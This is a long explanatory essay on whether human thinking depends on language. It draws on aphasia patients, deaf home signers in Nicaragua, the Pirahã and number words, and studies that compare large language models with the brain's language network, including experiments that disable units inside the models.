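Many words have several meanings, which is also decent evidence that communication shaped languages. Noam Chomsky has argued that a system for communication wouldn't have so many ambiguous words, but listeners can usually tell which meaning a speaker intends, so reusing short words saves effort. A code for private thought would gain nothing from ambiguity, because people normally know which meaning they have in mind. This evidence doesn't rule out that people also think in languages, since they could put a system designed for talking to a second use.

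This evidence counts against the narrow sufficiency claim. A person can have a working language network and still be unable to solve new problems, so we shouldn't expect a machine that reproduced only that network to have human-level intelligence. Cannell's remark that a true AGI would be much more than its linguistic cortex fits the medical evidence well. That evidence is a much weaker objection to the claim that a system could reach human level by learning from text, because such a system might develop its own counterpart of the multiple-demand network. Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that recent LLMs have started to do something like this.

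This evidence weakens the enabling claim less, at least in the version about transmission. Someone who calculates without using words may have learned how from a teacher who used them. Fedorenko and her co-authors say our species probably wouldn't have succeeded without the cumulative culture that language made possible. S.A.'s arithmetic is an example of that culture, since he relied on methods other people had invented, such as long division.

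Their account of evolution somewhat weakens the claim, though. The language network grew in our ancestors along with those for problem-solving and for understanding other people. Fedorenko and colleagues think parallel growth is more plausible than one network driving the growth of all the others. If so, language didn't arrive in an otherwise ape-like mind. It may have been decisive for what people could pass on, but some of the difference between humans and animals in what an individual can work out would have other causes.

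### Objections to the separation

The most serious gap in this evidence is that all the patients had language while they were growing up. Varley and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that number words may help children acquire ideas about numbers and that grammar might be a template for other nested systems.

Fedorenko and her colleagues answer that the brain's language areas are already separate from those for other thinking by about age four. That leaves less time in which language could have helped build the other abilities, but most four-year-olds have been talking for two or three years. The only direct test is to study people who grew up with little or no language.

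In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Jeffrey Watumull objects to the idea that language is a tool. He draws on Chomsky's theory of language and compares language to art, which can be useful without existing for its uses. He argues that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves.

The features that make languages easy to use don't refute this, because something can be useful without having a purpose. The patients are a bigger problem for it, because if language creates thoughts, it is hard to see how S.A. could find hidden rules or calculate with brackets. A defender of Chomsky's approach could answer that S.A.'s inner grammar was intact and the injury had only cut it off from words. Varley and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that language and mathematics share one mechanism for structure and aphasia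 disconnects it only from language.

Some of the test results are compatible with this. S.O. couldn't use grammar to work out who did what, but he correctly judged whether written sentences were grammatical in 35 of 40 cases, so he still knew a good deal of grammar. S.A. and P.R. scored 26 and 21, no better than chance. A shared mechanism would also have to lie outside the areas that respond to sentence structure, since arithmetic doesn't activate those. "Language" would then mean an abstract ability to combine ideas, which a person could have without being able to understand or produce a sentence, and nobody disputes that thinking needs some such ability.

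Other critics question whether the localiser finds all the language areas. The publications page of Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, lists three replies to critics in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* from 2024 and 2025, including one to a comment titled "Language is widely distributed throughout the brain". The criticism is important because any language areas the localiser misses might be active during reasoning, even if the ones it finds are quiet.

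Recent work, some of it using the same localiser, supports one of the critics' points, that language involves more of the brain than the frontal and temporal areas that most of the reasoning experiments measured. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) describes areas outside the core network that respond to language but whose contributions are still unknown. Several of these areas are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (2026) reports that the cerebellum can specialise for language even without its usual input from the opposite side of the cortex.

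However, a brain area can be active during language use without being part of a language system. Following a conversation requires hearing, memory, knowledge of the world and guesses about what the speaker wants, so a scan during conversation will show activity almost everywhere in the brain. A stronger criticism would be that some of the additional areas handle words or grammar and also support reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to find those areas in each person and check whether they also respond to arithmetic and logic.

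Even if they did, S.A.'s scores would be just as puzzling for anyone who thinks reasoning requires grammar. Varley and her colleagues tested what he understood and found that he couldn't use grammar, and that result doesn't depend on where in the brain grammar is processed.

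## People who grew up with little or no language

S.A. and the other patients with aphasia had language as they grew up, so their cases can't show whether a mind needs language to mature. Researchers have therefore looked for people who reached adulthood without language.

The most extreme case is a human raised by animals, who Cannell said would be just a smart animal. He presented this as a consequence of his theory of culture and gave no examples. The experiment would be unethical, and its result would be hard to interpret, because the child would miss out not only on language but also on teaching, tools, human affection and probably enough food. A stunted adult would fit Cannell's prediction without showing which of these losses caused the damage.

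People who lacked a shared language but had families, jobs and friends provide a much better test of the enabling claim than the best-known cases do.

### Feral children, Helen Keller and Ildefonso

Feral children seem to match Cannell's example, but the records are poor. A missionary in India said he had taken two girls, Kamala and Amala, from a wolves' den in 1920, but later investigators found much of his account unreliable. Victor, a boy of about 12, came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. The physician Jean Itard taught him for about five years, but Victor never learned to speak. Nobody knows how long he had lived alone, or whether his family had abandoned him because he was already disabled.

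Genie's case is better documented. The authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970, when she was 13, after her father had kept her tied up in a room and punished her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered grammar. She still did well on some visual tests. Years of abuse and near-total isolation could have harmed her mind in many ways besides depriving her of language.

Helen Keller had a loving family, but an illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months. Anne Sullivan began teaching her words shortly before Keller's seventh birthday. Keller later wrote that before her teacher came, she had not known that she existed. Zhu cites her case as a sign that human consciousness and agency may come from language.

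However, Keller was an adult recalling early childhood, and many people who always had language don't feel they were fully conscious at that age. She had also begun to talk before her illness and had invented dozens of gestures by the time Sullivan arrived. In her memoir, she describes locking her mother in the pantry and sitting outside, delighted, as she felt the pounding on the door. To do that, she must already have had some idea of how to get what she wanted.

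Ildefonso, a deaf man from Mexico, was 27 when Susan Schaller began teaching him sign language in Los Angeles. When she later asked what life without language had been like, the most he could say was that he didn't remember and now thought differently. That may be evidence of a profound change, but a person who can't remember how he used to think can't reliably describe the difference, and nobody had tested his reasoning before the lessons began.

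### Home signers and a new language

Nicaragua has provided far better evidence, because deaf people there grew up in the same country with very different amounts of language. Before the 1970s they had little contact with one another. A school in Managua had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The children had no sign language to learn, so they created one together, now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children learned it from this group, which researchers call the first cohort, and developed it further.

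Other deaf Nicaraguans never reached the school or the signing community. They are home signers, who communicate with hearing relatives and friends through gestures they largely invented themselves. Home sign isn't a complete language, but it can have some grammar, including a consistent way to mark the subject of a sentence. The relatives use it only with the deaf person and often don't fully understand it.

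Unlike Genie, the home signers in these studies had ordinary social lives. They also had almost no schooling, so comparing them with educated adults would mix up the effects of language with those of school. The better studies therefore also compare them with hearing Nicaraguans who speak Spanish but hardly went to school.

### Understanding false beliefs

For *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave deaf Nicaraguan adults and adolescents a false-belief test that required little language. According to Scientific American, participants saw pictures in which one boy moved a toy from under a bed while another boy was away. They then chose an ending in which the returning boy looked either under the bed or in the new place. The researchers also recorded how often participants used signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know".

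First-cohort adults used few mental-state signs and generally failed the false-belief test. The younger signers used more of these signs and did better, although they had fewer years of experience with other people. Over the next two years, participants whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs, which makes it less likely that the groups differed only in some fixed way, such as ability. But a person who starts using more mental-state signs has probably also been having more conversations, and the study couldn't separate the effects of the signs from those of the conversations.

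Gagne and Coppola (2017) also tested home signers in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. In one task, each participant saw plates of one, two and four cookies, picked the plate of four as the best, and then discovered that those cookies were fake. A newcomer arrived, and the participant earned money for predicting which plate the newcomer would pick. Another task used a matchbox that contained a key instead of matches. The table shows how many people passed each test.

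| Test | Home signers | First-cohort signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which picture another person can see | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Knowing what a photograph will show after someone replaces the object | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Predicting a newcomer's mistake about the cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Predicting a newcomer's mistake about the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

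The photograph test is a control, much like the photograph stories in the brain-imaging studies. The home signers could keep track of an outdated picture but not an outdated belief. They also did about as well as the other groups at judging how an object looked from the other side of a table.

Confusion about the game is unlikely to explain the wrong predictions. Everyone who made one expected the newcomer to choose what the participant now knew to be correct, such as the plate with two real cookies. People who were guessing would sometimes have chosen the plate with one.

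Only four home signers took the cookie test, though. If each had the same one-in-two chance of passing as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail about one time in 16. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) describes the same pattern, in which adult home signers can take another person's visual perspective but show limited understanding of false beliefs. Coppola co-wrote this paper too, so it isn't independent support.

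Half of the Spanish speakers failed the cookie test even though they had heard a full language since birth, so language alone doesn't guarantee success. Gagne and Coppola suggest that these people, like the home signers, spent most of their time with familiar people who could compensate when they misjudged someone. Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken the same test about ten years earlier and had not improved since. The gains that Pyers and Senghas saw therefore didn't extend to every kind of test.

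People who fail these tests may still have some grasp of other people's beliefs. Toddlers who give the wrong answer in a standard false-belief test often look towards the right place. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* points out that nobody had tracked the eye movements of the deaf Nicaraguan adults. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023) questions more generally whether false-belief tests justify claims of a lasting deficit.

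Adults who lost their grammar to aphasia could still reason about other people's false beliefs, but adults who never had a shared language could not. Both results would make sense if language is necessary, or at least very helpful, for acquiring this ability but unnecessary for using it later.

### Counting without number words

Home signers have similar trouble with exact numbers. *Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) tested four of them, aged 20 to 29. All four had jobs, could recognise money and compare its value, and were as good as their hearing siblings and friends at mentally rotating objects.

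When the researchers showed the home signers cards with one, two or three items, they always held up the right number of fingers. With larger sets and unlimited time, they were exactly right on only 44% of trials, though usually close. One man held up nine fingers for ten sheep. Another experiment suggests that they weren't just using their fingers as a rough gesture for "about this many". The researchers put objects in a box, showed the matching number of fingers, and then either stirred the objects, removed one or doubled the amount. The home signers repeated the original number 97% of the time after stirring, but never after the amount had changed.

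The home signers evidently understood that a set has an exact size, but had no reliable way to find it. When they had to match the number of items in a set they had seen or felt, they were right 33% of the time for sets larger than three. Unschooled Spanish speakers scored 91% and deaf users of American Sign Language 94%, so neither missing school nor being deaf explains the difference. The home signers sometimes used their fingers to keep track of visible objects, but none did so when an experimenter knocked on their fists and they had to knock back the same number of times.

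The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have a language but no exact number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed this by adding spools of thread one at a time and asking how many there were. People used *hói* for a single spool. But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word seems to mean something like "few".

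Fourteen Pirahã adults then had to put out as many balloons as there were spools. They were right on 54 of 56 trials when they could place their balloons alongside a visible line of spools, but on only 24 of 56 when the researchers hid the line first. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words let people remember a quantity and carry it from one place to another, but don't create the idea of exact quantity.

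Number words may have contributed to the near-perfect score, however. Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports that 14 Pirahã from another village scored only 32 of 56 on the easy task. Both groups scored 24 of 56 when the line was hidden. Frank and colleagues hadn't known that the linguist Keren Madora had been teaching people in the first village to count, using newly invented number words. Madora said that people did better once they had learned the words. Everett thinks her teaching is the most plausible explanation for the difference between the villages but says he can't be certain. If he is right, the Pirahã results are another case of an ability improving after people learned new words.

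The subtitle of *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) gives its main finding, that English speakers "match like Pirahã when you don't let them count". People who have counted since childhood still seem to have the same rough sense of large quantities as the Pirahã. Learning number words adds a method of counting, and people who can't use it have to estimate.

Late access to language may affect how well people keep track of even smaller numbers. This would be odd, because babies, monkeys and fish can keep track of two or three things. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) tested 153 children aged three to seven with a wooden elephant. An experimenter dropped balls into its head, and the children had to say whether all the balls had rolled out of the trunk.

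Children who had a language from birth were more likely than deaf children who got one later to be right on both trials with two or three balls (the odds were 2.58 times as high). Whether a child used English or American Sign Language made no significant difference. The early group's families were also better off, though the researchers adjusted for this. Two trials per child is limited evidence. The adult home signers did well with sets this small, so the late learners may only be delayed.

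### Grammar, words or other people's knowledge?

A deaf person without a shared language lacks several things. Without grammar, the person might find it hard to represent one person's thought inside another. Without words such as "seven" or "believe", they might have no convenient way to hold on to a particular idea. They also can't ask questions or get explanations, so they miss much of what other people know. The groups in these studies lacked different combinations of grammar, words and conversation.

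| Group | Grammar | Relevant words | Access to other people's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home signers | Some, in their own gestures | No counting system | Mostly through watching and simple gestures |
| First-cohort signers | A new sign language | Few signs for mental states | School and a signing community |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | A full language | Yes | Conversation, but little or no school |
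| Pirahã | A full language, though linguists dispute how complex its grammar is | No exact number words | Conversation in a community that doesn't count |

The comparisons in the table rule out several explanations for trouble with exact numbers. The Pirahã have grammar and plenty of conversation, so those aren't enough. Their community has little use for counting, which might explain their scores, but the home signers had trouble too, and they lived among people who counted every day. The unschooled Spanish speakers could count, so schooling isn't necessary. The Pirahã and the home signers both lacked a list of counting words or a substitute such as a tally.

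A counting list is also knowledge that other people invented, so for numbers, lacking the words is nearly the same as lacking the knowledge. A home signer could presumably have learned to use tally marks if somebody had managed to explain them, and Spaepen and colleagues allow that written numerals or an abacus might work as well as spoken words. The case of numbers is good evidence for the transmission version of the enabling claim, since the method came from other people and a shared language would have been the easiest way to learn it.

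It is less clear why people with little language have trouble understanding false beliefs. First-cohort signers had school, friends and a developing language, but few signs for thinking and knowing, which suggests that missing words were the cause. But *Signposts to Development*, by Woolfe, Want and Siegal, reports two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, in which deaf children of hearing parents, who had learned to sign late, did worse on false-belief tests than deaf children of deaf parents, who had signed from birth, even after the researchers took grammar into account. The late signers may have missed years of conversations about why someone is upset or mistaken, because hearing parents who can't sign well can't easily explain this to a deaf child.

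Grammar may still contribute to understanding false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies of language-delayed deaf children in which success on false belief tests depended on both vocabulary and understanding sentences with one clause inside another, such as "she thought that it was a cake". Children who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so correlations can't easily separate their effects. The age at which people learn language doesn't always predict their results. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* includes a study of deaf young adults in which the age of learning to sign made no significant difference to results on harder tests, though the study may have relied too heavily on written questions.

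Spatial tasks also hint that particular expressions matter. Pyers and other colleagues asked Nicaraguan signers to find hidden objects, including in a small room after the researchers had disoriented them. According to National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, first-cohort signers had no consistent way to express relations such as "left of" and struggled with these tasks. The two cohorts began signing at the same age and belonged to one community. In Wesleyan University's *Shusterman’s Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication*, the co-author Anna Shusterman explains that this makes the result hard to attribute to culture, whereas cultural differences often complicate comparisons between speakers of different languages.

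None of these groups had plenty of words and conversation but no grammar, so the effect of grammar on a developing mind has been tested less than the effects of words and conversation.

### More than a smart animal

The home signers grew up among people and learned a great deal by watching them, so they don't refute Cannell's claim about a child raised by animals. They do show that a person without a shared language can still hold a job, manage money and take another person's visual perspective. If Cannell is right about that child, much of the outcome must come from growing up without human company and example.

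Their gestures also set them apart from other apes. Nim had dozens of teachers but mostly signed to ask for things. The home signers had no language teacher, yet after Spaepen and colleagues showed them short animated stories, they could retell the stories to a relative. When the school in Managua brought many such children together, the children created a language that none of the adults around them knew. Human children therefore seem to have some of the abilities needed to create a language before they have one, and these may be part of what Nim lacked.

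## Comparisons of language models with the brain's language areas

When Cannell compares enlarging GPT-3 to enlarging the brain's language areas, he assumes that GPT-3 and those areas perform mostly the same computations. If they don't, we can infer little about the limits of LLMs from the limits of the language areas. If LLMs do what the language areas do and a good deal more, he underestimates them. Researchers have compared LLMs with brain recordings to look for similarities, and have disabled parts of LLMs to find out what else they contain.

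### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Researchers usually compare LLMs with the brain's language areas using an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from an LLM's activity. They record participants' brain activity while the participants read or hear sentences, then run the same sentences through the LLM. For each sentence, the LLM's units (artificial neurons) produce a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers use regression to fit weights that predict the signal at one point in the brain from these numbers. They leave some sentences out of the regression, use the fitted weights to predict the brain's responses to them, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

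If *x* is the list of activations for a sentence and *y* is the recorded signal, the regression finds the weights *w* that minimise the sum of (*y* − *w*·*x*)² over the training sentences, plus a penalty λ|*w*|² for large weights. An LLM often has more units than the experiment has sentences, so without the penalty the regression could fit the signals for the training sentences exactly, including the noise, and still predict the signals for new sentences poorly.

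Brain recordings are so noisy that even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, usually by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's, and divide the model's correlation by it. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, put the ceiling at 0.144 for one experiment in which people read short passages. A model with a correlation of 0.10 would score 0.10/0.144, or 69%. A correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the signal (0.144²), so a model could score 100% and leave about 98% unexplained. Much of that is presumably noise or differences between people, but a high score doesn't mean the model explains almost everything the brain was doing.

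### The studies behind Cannell's claim

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). The best models came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on some of the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the recordings better, but performance on other language tasks was not clearly related to the match.

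*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022), by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, compared language models with brain recordings of 102 people reading 400 separate sentences. It too found that the match depended mainly on how well a model could predict words from context.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Activity in the language areas carried information about the next word before the listener heard it. Other people who guessed each next word from the transcript were right about 28% of the time, and they tended to be right on words to which GPT-2 gave a high probability. In another paper, the group reported that successive layers of GPT-2 XL matched successive moments of activity in the language areas. But surprising words set off brain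 activity that had no counterpart in the model.

Cannell concluded that LLMs and the linguistic cortex learn from similar data with the same objective, predicting what comes next. He thinks they end up with mostly the same computations because "the task itself determines the solution". He limited this claim to the linguistic cortex, not the whole brain, and called the limited claim uncontroversial. Byrnes was fairly sure that several prominent researchers would disagree, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, one of Schrimpf's co-authors.

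The evidence that the brain predicts words is weaker than the evidence that it resembles language models. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites Antonello and Huth's 2023 argument that the match reflects shared features rather than a shared objective. A system has to learn word meanings and grammar to predict words, but it would also have to learn them to translate or answer questions. The brain could therefore resemble a next-word predictor without being one, although Goldstein's recordings from before each word are some direct evidence that it does predict.

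### What the score leaves open

Another forum member looked at one of the papers Cannell had cited and thought it showed much less than he claimed. Certain brain areas and certain units in a network can both respond to "cat" without the two systems using the information in the same way.

Byrnes makes a similar point with his example of a visual cortex that only seems to match a plain neural network. He added that the plain network would probably make mistakes on strange inputs that the real visual cortex could handle. Many experiments would miss this, he argued, because they only look for correlations while people see ordinary material.

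Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues develop this criticism in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a network that relies on texture can give the same answer as a person who relies on shape. Experimenters can separate the two cues by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. People call the resulting picture a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want more experiments like this and less reliance on scores from natural images, and Byrnes recommends their discussion of LLMs for the same reason.

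In *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found this kind of problem in the language data. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar recordings. Earlier studies often split sentences randomly between the training and test sets, so a test sentence could have neighbours in the training set. With such a split, a trivial measure of the sentences' closeness in time predicted brain activity better than LLMs did. With a better split, sentence length, position in the passage and fixed representations of word meaning explained most of the LLMs' score on the passage-reading data. Grammar and the effect of context on meaning explained a little more.

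AlKhamissi and colleagues responded by holding out entire topics, so that a model trained on one set of passages had to predict responses to passages about something else. This halved the raw score of trained models. Untrained models with random weights still scored about half as much as trained ones. Averaging the representations of a sentence's words did better than using the last word alone. A random network evidently preserves enough information about which words a sentence contains for the regression to use.

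The near-perfect scores also come from only some of the recordings. The table shows ceilings and scores that AlKhamissi and colleagues report for SmolLM2-360M, a small LLM, after training on 4 trillion tokens. A score of 1 means the model reached the ceiling.

| What participants did | Noise ceiling (correlation) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people read short passages, one sentence at a time (two experiments) | 0.086 and 0.144 | 1.05 |
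| 5 people read eight-word sentences, with electrodes on the brain | 0.222 | 0.82 |
| 5 people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences | 0.559 | 0.63 |
| 5 people listened to eight stories | 0.178 | 0.13 |
| 5 people listened to two other stories | 0.181 | 0.05 |

The score of 1.05 can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling is an estimate. The low scores on stories may be partly due to the recordings. But following a story is much closer to everyday language use than reading isolated sentences, so if LLMs and the language areas performed mostly the same computations, one would hope for a better match on stories.

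### Stronger evidence of similarity

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used an LLM to change brain activity as well as predict it. They fitted an encoding model to the brain responses of five people who had read 1,000 six-word sentences. They then used the model to search a large collection of text for new sentences predicted to produce an especially strong or weak response. When new participants read those sentences, their language areas responded as predicted. Unusual, surprising sentences tended to produce strong responses.

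This is better evidence than a correlation on ordinary sentences because the researchers chose the sentences to test the model's predictions. But it doesn't refute Byrnes's objection, because a plain network that had learned the same visual features as a convolutional one could probably also pick out images that would activate the convolutional network.

Other researchers have changed the LLM instead. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to stop matching brain recordings while remaining able to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tests than control models that kept the match. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), researchers disabled the parts of six LLMs that are important for all the languages tested. The models then predicted brain activity less well, mainly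 in the language areas. Disabling the parts most important to English, Chinese or French had a smaller effect.

These experiments suggest that the match depends on information the LLM uses to process language, and isn't just a result of fitting a regression with thousands of variables. They are less informative about how either system processes that information. Word meanings, for example, would help an LLM and predict brain activity even if the LLM and the brain combined words into sentences in completely different ways.

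Byrnes regarded the difference in learning as the main clue that the computations differ. In 2024, however, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear in ten years, predicted brain responses nearly as well as models trained on far more. This weakens the idea that LLMs resemble the language areas only because they were trained on far more text than any person encounters. It doesn't show that LLMs learn the way people do, because a model can predict brain responses without having a child's command of the language.

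The evidence supports a modest version of Cannell's claim, that LLMs are the best available models of the information in the language areas, at least while people read short texts. Encoding models cannot establish his stronger claim, that LLMs and the language areas perform mostly the same computations.

### Two kinds of linguistic competence

Even a perfect match between an LLM and the brain's language areas would not show whether the LLM contains anything else. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) approach this question in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* by separating two kinds of competence.

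Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. An English speaker can tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that the verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" has to agree with "dogs", not the nearer word "bedroom". Formal competence also includes knowing many oddities, such as that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

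Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge, and an understanding of the situation and other people. Someone who says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" needs grammar to form the sentence, but also has to know the law and apply it. Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the brain, where the language network handles formal competence and other networks handle most of what functional competence requires.

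People easily confuse language ability with thinking ability because nearly every fluent speaker they have met could also think. Mahowald and colleagues describe two resulting mistakes. One is to assume that a system good at language must be good at thinking, which is close to the claim that a language module would be enough for human-level AI. The other is to assume that a system bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. GPT-2 illustrates why both are wrong. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it produced grammatical sentences that made little sense, including "people are just machines".

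In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy. LLMs have since become much better at reasoning, so the judgment about functional competence is out of date, but the distinction between the two doesn't depend on it. Mahowald and colleagues also predicted that a model which uses language as people do might need separate mechanisms for formal competence. They recognised that a model can learn a lot about the world from text, because people have written down so much of what they know. So a system can acquire functional competence through language even if that competence isn't part of language.

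### Outgrowing the language network

If the brain's language network mainly handles formal competence, an LLM's resemblance to it should increase while the model learns grammar and then level off, even as the model's reasoning continues to improve. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared saved copies from 34 stages of each model's training with the five sets of brain recordings. They also gave the models two tests of grammar and six tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning.

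The match with the brain hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and stayed about level for the remaining 290 billion or so. Scores on the grammar tests also levelled off early. Scores on the other tests kept rising and predicted the match with the brain significantly less well than grammar scores did.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar result with a different measure. During training, LLMs become better at predicting activity in the left half of the brain than in the right. This difference tracks the models' formal competence more closely than their functional competence. The comparison is a useful check because the language network is mostly on the left, and a general improvement in the model wouldn't obviously favour one side.

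Language models eventually become less like human readers as they get very good at predicting text. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the reading times of 180 people, who tend to slow down at unexpected words. Early in training, the models' match to the brain rose along with their match to these reading times, but the relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens. LLMs eventually guess the next word better than people do, so they may predict words that surprise a person. Larger models also didn't match the brain better when the researchers used the same number of units from each model. Earlier comparisons may have favoured large models by including more units from them in the regression.

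The evidence that formal competence drives the match has weaknesses. SmolLM2-360M was meant to confirm the result in another family of models. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, its average on the functional tests rose only from 0.52 to 0.57, while its match with the brain rose from 0.50 to 0.54, with ups and downs in between. These results are compatible with the theory but are a weak test of it. The theory is also somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that the words in a sentence contribute more to the match than its grammar does. One explanation is that a model learns word meanings at about the same time as grammar, so either could account for the early rise in the match.

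AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't compare the models with the multiple-demand or theory-of-mind networks, because the sentences in the available recordings don't engage those networks reliably. Their experiment therefore didn't establish the claim in the title of a forum post about the research, *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*. The researchers expect the match with the multiple-demand network to grow as a model's reasoning improves, but testing this will require recordings of people solving many individual problems. LLMs keep gaining abilities after their match with the language network levels off, but we don't yet know whether those abilities work as they do in a brain.

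### Switching off language units

Researchers can also look for a language network inside an LLM and disable it, which they can't do to a healthy person. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted the language localiser from brain imaging. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the nonsense. That is about 1,300 units in an LLM with 131,072 at the outputs of its layers.

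These units behaved much like the brain's language areas. They responded most to sentences, less to jumbled words or to nonsense with normal grammar, and least to jumbled nonsense. They also responded more to English than to equations or computer code. When the researchers set these units to zero, the models could no longer write. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B kept repeating "fool", but it still finished the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were set to zero. Across ten models, disabling one unit in 800 noticeably lowered scores on language tests.

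The team had less success with other networks. They looked for multiple-demand units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for theory-of-mind units with the same two kinds of story that brain researchers use. Damaging these units had the expected effect on mathematics in only three of ten models, and on questions about beliefs in only four. A model without its language units also couldn't do any task posed in words. The team therefore concluded that LLMs didn't show the clear separation between language and thought that human patients do. S.A. could do sums because he could still read the digits, but the damaged models had no way to take in a problem without their language units.

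*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* gives reasons to doubt that the experiment found a language network. A few units in any LLM have activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours', and a search for large differences is likely to pick them. Even a slight loss of precision in those units can ruin a model. Setting any unit to zero can also cause damage unrelated to its usual function, because the rest of the network may never have received that value during training.

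Instead, they looked for circuits, the small sets of connections that a model needs for a task. To check a circuit, they ran the model on a sentence such as "The keys on the cabinet" but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still predicted "are", the circuit contained most of what the task required. They found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five LLMs, each large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

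Two formal circuits typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional circuit. This difference is too small to suggest one unified language area. But the division was clearer when the researchers used one task's circuit to do another task. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, but recovery was only 1 to 5% when one task was formal and the other functional. The formal circuits seem to share some important parts, even though most of their connections differ.

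Han and colleagues found a much cleaner separation, partly because they studied larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters rather than 2 to 8 billion. They also divided thinking into formal, physical and social reasoning, which the circuit study had combined into one functional category. When they grouped the 46 tasks only by which neurons they shared, the groups largely matched the four domains neuroscientists would have predicted.

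The damaged models also made errors similar to those of different patients. Models without the most important neurons for a language task made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, while models without the most important neurons for physical reasoning reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This double dissociation counts against the narrow sufficiency claim, since a model can be fluent and still reason badly about what floats or breaks.

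These results seem to contradict the experiment in which models without language units could do nothing. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set neurons to zero, so the method of disabling neurons probably isn't the main reason for the difference. They disabled only the 0.1% of neurons that most affected the answer to one narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A model that loses those neurons is more like a patient who has trouble with grammar than one who can't understand speech at all. Their experiment therefore shows that reasoning doesn't depend on the neurons that handle verb agreement, but it doesn't show that an LLM could reason without being able to read.

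### How firm are the modules?

Several other experiments have found less separation, or that the separation depends on the method. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models, including five that also process images. Disabling units that responded weakly to a kind of problem sometimes lowered performance more than disabling those that responded strongly. Units picked out by the mathematics localiser often mattered more for understanding beliefs than the theory-of-mind units did. A unit can evidently be active during a task without contributing much to it, just as a brain area can be active in a scan without contributing much to the task.

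The results also depend on how many units are disabled. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Disabling 5% of units lowered scores by 15.17% for the grammar units and 12.72% for random ones. Disabling that many units does harm almost regardless of which ones are chosen, so the comparison reveals little.

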